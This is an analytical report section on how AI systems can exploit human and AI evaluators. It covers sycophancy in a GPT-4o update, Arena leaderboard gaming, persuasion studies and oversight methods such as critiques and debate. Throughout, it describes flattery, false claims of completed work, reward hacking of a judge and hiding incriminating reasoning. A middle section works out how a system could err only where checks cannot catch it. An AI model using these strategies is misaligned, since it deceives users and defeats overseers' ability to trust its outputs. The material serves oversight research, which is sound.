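Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested the role of the network more directly in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. When they used standard networks to make small changes to pictures, people's answers hardly changed. Within the same size limits, changes made with robustified networks, which are trained to withstand adversarial changes, strongly disrupted what people reported seeing and could push their answers towards a category chosen in advance.

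This is probably because standard networks respond to faint patterns that mean nothing to people. A program searching for the most effective small change finds those patterns first, so the change fools the network but not people. Robust training removes much of this sensitivity, and the changes that still work on the network are more often noticeable to people too. Standard networks fail here for the same reason as the glitchy predictor in the best-of-n example.

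This may also explain why a tiny, imperfect network was enough in the squares task, while large, accurate networks had so little effect on what people saw. The adversary in the squares task could decide only whether each square would pay on each trial, so it had little room to find the network's peculiarities. An image has many thousands of values to adjust. An AI's written answers probably fall between the two, since the number of possible texts is enormous but training usually keeps the policy close to ordinary language.

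### Persuading one person and persuading people in general

Unlike these experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) separates knowledge of a particular person from knowledge of people in general. The researchers had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, and measured how much their opinions changed.

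Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion on average. Training a model to be persuasive in general had a much larger effect, increasing persuasion by as much as 51%, and instructions about how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. One form of the training used best-of-n selection for persuasion instead of approval. A reward model predicted how persuasive several possible replies would be, so that the chatbot could send the one with the highest score.

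An AI trying to change people's political views appears to gain much more from knowing what works on most people than from knowing who it is talking to. General persuasion doesn't require telling users apart, unlike the targeting of gameable users in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. A richer profile of each person might help more than the information these models had, but the weak results for digital twins suggest that a detailed profile doesn't guarantee a good prediction.

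The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. People were most persuaded by conversations full of facts and evidence, or what looked like them, and models pushed to make more claims got more of them wrong. The false claims may therefore have been a by-product of the search for persuasive replies rather than what made the replies persuasive. The outcome still resembles the made-up evidence in the study by Wen and colleagues.

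In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Expert persuaders presumably have a good practical sense of how people react, so the result shows that an AI doesn't need a perfect model of its audience to beat them at persuasion. The AI may have done so without predicting its audience better than they did, because a language model can produce relevant facts and arguments on almost any subject faster than a person can.

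## Deployed systems trained or selected on user approval

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users. The company published two accounts of what went wrong, so the case is unusually well documented for a commercial system trained partly on user approval.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains updates to ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's answers for being correct, helpful and safe, for following OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and for being liked by users. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and adjustments to how the model used its memory of the user. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down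 ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly.

Changes that are harmless on their own can add up in this way. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below an honest one, while user ratings score it 0.5 points above. Training favours flattery once the ratings make up more than 37.5% of the total reward. If they start at 30% and two separate changes each add 5 percentage points, neither change alone is enough to favour flattery, but the two together are. This happens even if the ratings become no better at predicting what users like.

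The two accounts differ slightly on how new the ratings were. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how the company teaches its models, whereas the later account calls the reward based on this feedback "additional". Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings less directly. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the later account to mean that this was the first such reward, and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

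### Why the tests missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

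The A/B test was unlikely to expose flattery because it also measured approval, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and usage. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well on all of these measures. The expert testers noticed something, and theirs was the only check described in either account that did so without depending on whether users were pleased.

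OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the new model was in use for roughly five days. In that time it had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports of it supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

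Users in the A/B test liked a model that the public soon complained about, and the reason is unclear. OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A compliment may please someone the first time and annoy them by the twentieth, in which case the ratings correctly predicted approval of single answers but not approval of the model after a few days. The complaints may also have come from a vocal minority while most users remained content. The episode was partly a case of overoptimization if approval eventually fell, but closer to pure exploitation if most users stayed content. The published information doesn't settle which explanation is right.

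The flattery was also easy to notice because so many people received it. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, one policy misbehaved only with the most susceptible 2% of users. A deployed policy that did the same would have produced far fewer complaints.

### How much a thumbs-up reveals

A thumbs-up contains very little information about the person who gives it. It rates a whole answer without giving a reason, and it comes only from users who choose to rate. A reward based on such ratings can still capture a small bias because a popular chatbot collects so many of them.

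Suppose half of all rated answers are flattering, and users approve of 75% of those and 70% of the rest. Someone who knew only these rates and whether each answer was flattering could tell an approved answer from a disapproved one about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet about 2,500 ratings would usually be enough to detect the difference in approval rates. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one in a thousand of them rated one answer, a week's ratings could be enough to detect a difference of less than half a percentage point.

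These figures are invented, except for the number of users. OpenAI has not published how accurately its reward predicted users' ratings, how much weight it gave the reward, or what the same update would have done without it. The episode is good evidence that the incentive to flatter operates in a real product, and OpenAI thinks user feedback contributed. But the episode cannot show how accurate a predictor has to be, because the reward's accuracy is unknown and several things changed at once.

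Memory is one of those other changes. OpenAI had seen cases where the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. A more detailed model of each user may therefore have contributed to the sycophancy, though nothing in either account suggests that it was necessary.

### The Llama 4 model that voters preferred

Chatbot Arena gives developers another reason to seek approval, because its users' votes determine a public ranking. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1,417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Beebom's *Meta Releases Llama 4 AI Models*. But Meta earned that score with an "experimental" chat version that differed from the model it released for download.

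LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The model's answers in them were consistently long and heavily formatted, with many emoji, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Surge AI describes the model responding to "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emoji, but without giving the time. Surge AI sells human evaluations of AI, so it competes with free voting.

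LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also promised to tighten its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had labelled this one as experimental. By September 2025, LMArena's policy was to list only generally available models.

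When LMArena tested the ordinary version of Maverick, it ranked 32nd. The two versions may also have differed in how useful their answers were, so the fall of 30 places does not measure exploitation. The Decoder adds that neighbouring models often had nearly the same score, so a modest difference in votes can move a model many places. The case still shows that a developer can produce a version of a model that voters like much better than the version it releases.

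### Ranking models with style held constant

*Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that started the site, explains one way to estimate how much of a model's rank comes from presentation, which is to include style in the calculation. The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model one score. Style control adds terms for the difference between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. It divides each difference by the two answers' total, so 20 extra words count for much more between two short answers than between two long ones. A model's score then represents its strength against an opponent whose answers have a similar style.

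Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while those for the three kinds of formatting were between 0.019 and 0.031. If LMSYS scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong opponent's won 56% of the time. That is close to the largest effects Sharma and colleagues found in crowdworkers' choices. Such small advantages were enough to change the ranking, as these examples from August 2024 show.

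| Model | Rank from votes alone | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2 mini fell 12 places and Claude 3 Opus rose six, although the leading model kept its place. These changes don't prove that voters were wrong, because the correction could also remove credit that a model deserves, as LMSYS acknowledges. Its example is an answer that is both longer and better because it explains its reasoning step by step.

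Length and formatting also explain only part of the experimental Maverick's success. When LMArena controlled for them, the model fell from second place to fifth, still far above the ordinary version's 32nd. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* therefore also controlled for emoji and emotional tone, as judged by a language model, and the experimental Maverick dropped further. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But when LMArena accounted for length, formatting, emoji and tone together, the coefficients for tone were much smaller than the one for length, which suggests that cheerful answers also had other advantages. The number of emoji made almost no difference.

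In the same analysis, very negative answers, which were blunt or even angry, beat neutral ones 54% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that voters simply want to be pleased. LMArena's example is a flat rejection of a nonsensical question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. Voters may like a firm correction when the mistake is obvious, which would fit Sharma and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers preferred the truth more reliably on easier misconceptions.

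Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also found strong preferences for length and formatting on a separate leaderboard, where users compare answers during their ordinary conversations. A reward model can pick up preferences like these from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to introduce a significant bias.

### Letting the voters choose between models

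A developer can sometimes enter several versions of a model and see which one wins, rather than predict what voters will like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting those on the site's separate leaderboard for images. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

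This is best-of-n selection applied to whole models, using real votes instead of a predictor. It can raise the published score because the winning model scored well by chance or because voters really prefer it.

To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. *Our response*, by the site's operator, now called Arena, objects that this difference is within the margin of error. That is correct, but choosing the highest score turns random error into an advantage. The margins in this test correspond to a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points above its real level. On the usual scale, it would appear to have a 53% chance of beating an opponent that is actually its equal.

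The two sides disagree about how large the effect is. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena replies that the gain in such a simulation depends on how much variation the researchers assume, and puts the real figure at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It also says the advantage disappears as new votes come in. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions, Arena planned to mark its model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

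Fresh votes remove luck, but a version that voters really do prefer would keep its lead, even if they preferred it for writing more persuasive wrong answers. Arena's argument that any sizeable lasting gain must come from "substantial model improvements" therefore holds only if approval and true quality are the same thing. Nobody outside Meta knows how its 27 versions differed, so it isn't clear how much of this happened. In principle, this route to exploitation requires no model of the evaluators, because the developer observes approval directly.

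Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Chatbot Arena data helps. When they raised its share of a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. Arena points out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how human voters would have reacted. The model could also have improved by practicing the kinds of questions users ask, without learning anything about their taste.

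### Sycophancy checks and leaderboards in late 2026

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to make sycophancy tests part of its launch process and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. In preliminary A/B tests of GPT-5, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results. These are relative changes, so a fall of 69% could mean a drop from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%.

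In its mid-2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but qualifies this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses, an opposite fault. A developer who measured only agreement could reduce it by making the model disagree with everyone, so a useful test also has to include users who are right.

Developers have also begun to measure explicit reasoning about evaluators. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "verbalized metagaming" for cases where a model's written reasoning considers how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. It distinguishes this from "oversight gaming", where the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test. Both measures depend on what the model writes down. OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6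 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A low count could therefore mean that a model rarely thinks about its graders or that it rarely writes such thoughts down.

For some tasks, developers can now use automatic checks instead of human approval, since a program can test code or compare a mathematical answer with the correct one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how much of its current training relies on these checks. OpenAI's 2025 list of reward signals included correctness and users' preferences but didn't give their weights. Anthropic's crowd workers were still choosing between outputs for Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. Automatic checks also don't cover personal advice, where a program has no correct answer to compare with and flattery is a particular risk.

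Chatbot Arena's operator has continued to find voting habits unrelated to quality. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* described two such habits in votes cast during ongoing conversations. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both.

It has also started to rank AI agents. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, uses signals from the agents' work, such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask the agent to try again. Some of these signals still measure approval, because a user may download a file before finding the mistake in it. The signals can also reward the wrong thing even when users judge the work correctly. Until the end of September, the score for following corrections counted only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so agents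 that made more mistakes had more chances to score well.

In October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index that covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion". The last presumably means presenting unfinished or failed work as done, as the simulated assistant did when it claimed its failed bookings had gone through. Votes are a poor way to detect this, because a user who believes the claim has no reason to vote against the response.

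## Evaluators with more time, help or repeated checks

Most of the evidence so far comes from evaluators who judged each answer once, often within minutes, and whose rejections had little consequence for the AI. Someone who thinks exploitation needs near-perfect prediction can reply that in serious oversight, evaluators would check repeatedly, and one proven deception might end a system's use.

### Passing ten checks in a row

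Suppose a system gives ten wrong answers, an evaluator checks each one once, and the results are independent. If each answer has a 65% chance of passing, as in the best-of-16 example, all ten pass about 1% of the time. If each has a 99% chance, all ten pass about 90% of the time. Extending the earlier calculation for other predictors to ten answers gives this table.

| Pairwise accuracy | One wrong answer accepted | Ten in a row accepted |
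|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 67% | 65% | 1.3% |
| 75% | 81% | 12% |
| 86% | 95% | 60% |
| 100% | 99.7% | 97% |

With ten checks, the chance of escaping detection stays close to zero until accuracy passes about 70%, and most of the increase comes above 75%.

Near-perfect prediction therefore matters when a single detection carries a large penalty. Suppose an accepted wrong answer earns G more reward than an honest answer, and a rejected one earns L less. The wrong answer has the higher expected reward only if its chance of acceptance exceeds L/(G + L), which is 50% if L equals G and 99% if L is 99 times G. Ordinary RLHF is usually far from the second case. When a model cannot solve a problem, admitting this may score no better than a wrong answer that the evaluator catches. L is then about zero, and even a small chance of acceptance gives the wrong answer the higher expected reward.

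Checking one answer ten times protects less than the table suggests, because evaluators tend to miss the same things. In the earlier example of shared tastes, a predictor that knew only what evaluators had in common got 82% of its chosen answers accepted. If ten checks were independent and each had an 82% chance of accepting an answer, all ten would accept it 14% of the time. Because these evaluators share tastes, ten of them would all accept the same answer about 26% of the time. Repeated checks don't help at all with a mistake that no evaluator can see. Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar problem with safety assessments of AI systems. The evidence may come from agents that share weights and training data, and the researchers who review it may share biases, so errors in the evidence are likely to be correlated.

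### Erring only when confident

A system that can choose when to give a wrong answer can exploit its evaluators even if their checks would catch most wrong answers. It has to recognise the cases in which a wrong answer would pass, and answer honestly in the rest.

Whether a mediocre predictor can find wrong answers that are almost certain to be accepted depends on how its accuracy is distributed across answers. In the bell-curve model, where its predictions are equally imprecise for every answer, this takes a very good predictor. At 67% accuracy, only about one wrong answer in five million scores high enough to have a 99% chance of acceptance, compared with about one in 23 at 86% accuracy.

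But suppose that evaluators accept 30% of wrong answers overall, and that one wrong answer in 20 concerns something they cannot check, such as whether a booking went through, where they accept 99%. A predictor that can only recognise these cases has a pairwise accuracy of only about 58%. A system that erred only in these cases would still pass ten checks in a row about 90% of the time. It would have to give up 19 out of 20 opportunities to deceive evaluators, so strict checking would make it deceive them less often but would not require it to predict them better.

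Such a system also has to learn which cases are safe. It cannot learn this by trial and error if the first failure ends its use, but it could learn it beforehand, in training where rejections have little consequence. A hundred verdicts would usually be enough to tell a 99% chance of acceptance from a 90% chance, since they would include about one rejection at 99% and ten at 90%. What it learns will help later only if the strict evaluators miss the same things as the ones in training.

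### What a policy learns from being caught

Training on approval tends to leave the mistakes that evaluators miss, as Bowkis and colleagues argue. Suppose that 60 of a model's 100 wrong answers contain obvious mistakes, which evaluators catch 90% of the time, and 40 contain subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. Evaluators therefore miss 42 wrong answers. After further training, half of the 60 answers with obvious mistakes become correct or honest, and the other half contain subtle mistakes instead. The model now gives only 70 wrong answers, but evaluators miss 63 of them. In this example, undetected errors increase whenever subtle mistakes replace more than one in nine of the obvious ones.

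Similarly, filtering out false claims of success in the simulated booking experiments left subtler manipulation. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes one example, examined by hand, in which the lie detector responded mainly to whether a statement was true but also to some irrelevant features. A policy trained against such a detector can raise its score by becoming honest or by changing those features.

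Detection helps more reliably when developers respond by improving the evaluator's view, as they did with the white lines for the robot hand. It also matters why an evaluator rejected an answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that most studies of assisted evaluation record only whether the verdict was right. They compiled long solutions in which experts had marked the actual errors. Part of the collection contains arguments that reach the right verdict on whether a program is correct but misidentify its faults. An evaluator who relied on such arguments would score well for a while, but might not on harder problems.

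### Twenty minutes of research

Giving evaluators more time is the simplest remedy for hurried judgment. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes to research each question online. The study used 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each choice was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. They gave a final estimate after the research. Half of them also received questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

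The group with this guidance was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, so the guidance didn't help overall. GPT-4 had answered 75% of the questions correctly, so participants would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it. Their research helped somewhat, since they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But they still became more confident in its wrong answers after looking for evidence, and several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions suggested for checking the wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

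The same paper reanalyses a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, which found that people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model did alone. In the transcripts for one of the two tasks, a test of factual knowledge, people who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages than those who ended up with a wrong one (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and accuracy was highest where people had sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. The pattern does not prove this, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. The other task, on long stories, showed no such pattern.

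An evaluator who accepts the AI's answer whenever they don't know the right one is very easy to exploit. The AI only has to predict what that person knows, and as it takes on harder work, the evaluator knows enough to catch fewer of its mistakes. More time helps only if the evaluator can find evidence that the answer is wrong. The participants, who had 20 minutes, were not experts and the AI was a 2023 model, so specialists given the same time might do much better.

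### Written critiques

A critique can show an evaluator evidence they would have missed. Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that critiques written by a language model helped people find flaws in summaries, although the critiques sometimes described problems that did not exist. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they also wrote better critiques.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critiques on programming problems and visual puzzles, using only AI models as judges. In each of five pairings of a stronger and a weaker model, the stronger model proposed an answer, and a second copy of that model acted as critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the answer. The weaker model saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended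 its answer without a critic.

In three pairings, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while rejections of right answers hardly changed. Repeated checks would magnify a gain of this size. If wrong answers passed 55% of the time instead of 65%, ten in a row would pass 0.25% of the time instead of 1.3%. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge did less checking of its own after receiving the critic's input. Further rounds of rebuttal produced no measurable improvement in any pairing. Nobody trained the proposers against the assisted judges, so these results are little guide to how well the judges would withstand optimization.

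*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes a small simulation that did include such training. A language model gave one-word clues in a version of the game Codenames, and a program guessed words from each clue until it hit a forbidden one. The evaluators were also programs, with flaws that the researchers chose. One overlooked two of the four forbidden words, and another underestimated how closely two of them matched the clue. In the critique condition, a second model pointed out forbidden words that the guesser might pick, and the evaluator only had to check these claims. In some runs, the researchers also rewarded the clue-giver for fooling the evaluator. The table gives the average number of words guessed correctly.

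| Evaluator | No help | No help, rewarded for fooling | Critiques | Critiques, rewarded for fooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 3.29 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Overlooks words | 2.78 | 1.73 | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Misjudges words | 2.69 | 1.46 | 2.60 | 2.40 |

Critiques fully compensated for words the evaluator overlooked. They did not correct misjudgment, because an evaluator who weighs a word wrongly still does so after a critique points the word out. Even when the evaluator misjudged words, rewarding the AI for fooling the evaluator did less damage with critiques than without, though the two conditions also scored clues differently. If people behave like these evaluators, assistance should help most with invented quotations and untested code, and least with flattery, where the evaluator has overlooked nothing.

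### Debate before human judges

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and an evaluator, called the judge, picks one. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debate led to more accurate verdicts than a single adviser when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. They also found that more persuasive debaters improved accuracy further. The advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, so some of it probably came from debaters quoting useful evidence.

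Newer studies have tested debate on people with mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate helped people judge disputed factual claims more accurately than a single adviser did, especially people who started with mainstream views. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds reached 78.5%.

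*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics. The participants were selected so that about half began with a false general belief. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three short turns each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser, which defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

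The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but judging from the percentages, there were only about 92 judges, and their final accuracy was within two standard errors of 50%. The judges also started well below 50%, so some of the gain could have come from people becoming less sure of a false belief. The researchers then pooled these judges with those who later discussed the debate in groups. Among the 28% who were most confident after reading the debate, 75% were right, compared with 61% overall. A developer could train only on confident verdicts, although one in four of those would still be wrong.

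Combining human verdicts helped more than discussion did. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy. Enlarging panels of AI judges from three to seven did not significantly improve it either. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority often switched to the majority's verdict, and did so more often when the minority was right. Ten copies of one model are therefore a poor substitute for the ten independent checks in the table.

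Both studies compared debate with an adviser that was assigned a side and so might have to defend a falsehood. An adviser that chooses which answer to defend is harder to beat, because today's models are usually right and deferring to them already works fairly well. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published study in which any form of assistance had beaten such an adviser when the judges were people and the adviser was a frontier model.

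Debate also leaves some of the judge's biases in place. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story they had not read. The researchers rewrote the arguments of one side, sometimes the correct one and sometimes not, to exploit a common bias such as a preference for longer answers or technical language. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, enough to turn an even split into about 59 to 41. Only 30% of participants could tell which side was biased, and they chose that side less often than the others did.

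None of the rewriting used information about the individual judge. The researchers did use six AI models as a rough predictor of people, keeping a rewritten debate only if it changed at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and moved none the other way. The rewrites that passed this test also swayed people. Only one side used these techniques, so the study cannot show whether their effects would cancel out if both sides did, as one might expect between two equally trained debaters.

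### Training against a judge with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers eventually fell. The trained model learned crude tricks, including comments written as if by the judge, which appeared in nearly all its answers late in training.

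The researchers then trained the same model to play two roles, solver and critic, and rewarded the critic when the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts kept roughly the same accuracy as before, but for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the real answers, and it did not collapse afterwards. When the researchers weakened the judge, the solver exploited it sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic largely made up for this.

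The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. It often bluffed when facing the weakened judge, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this here but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. In similar work by Wells and colleagues, the solver's accuracy improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

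Assistance can therefore replace one predictable evaluator with another. A judge who always trusts the critic has the critic's blind spots, and a policy can learn those from the combined verdicts just as it learned the judge's. The critic in the Gemini experiment seems to have helped because it kept changing. In preliminary runs, a fixed critic gave no better results than no critic. A critic that trained alongside the solver could learn to attack each new trick as it appeared, so the solver had to predict an evaluator that was also improving. Training the critic this way worked with an AI judge on problems with definite answers, but nobody has yet shown that it works with people judging questions of taste or personal advice.
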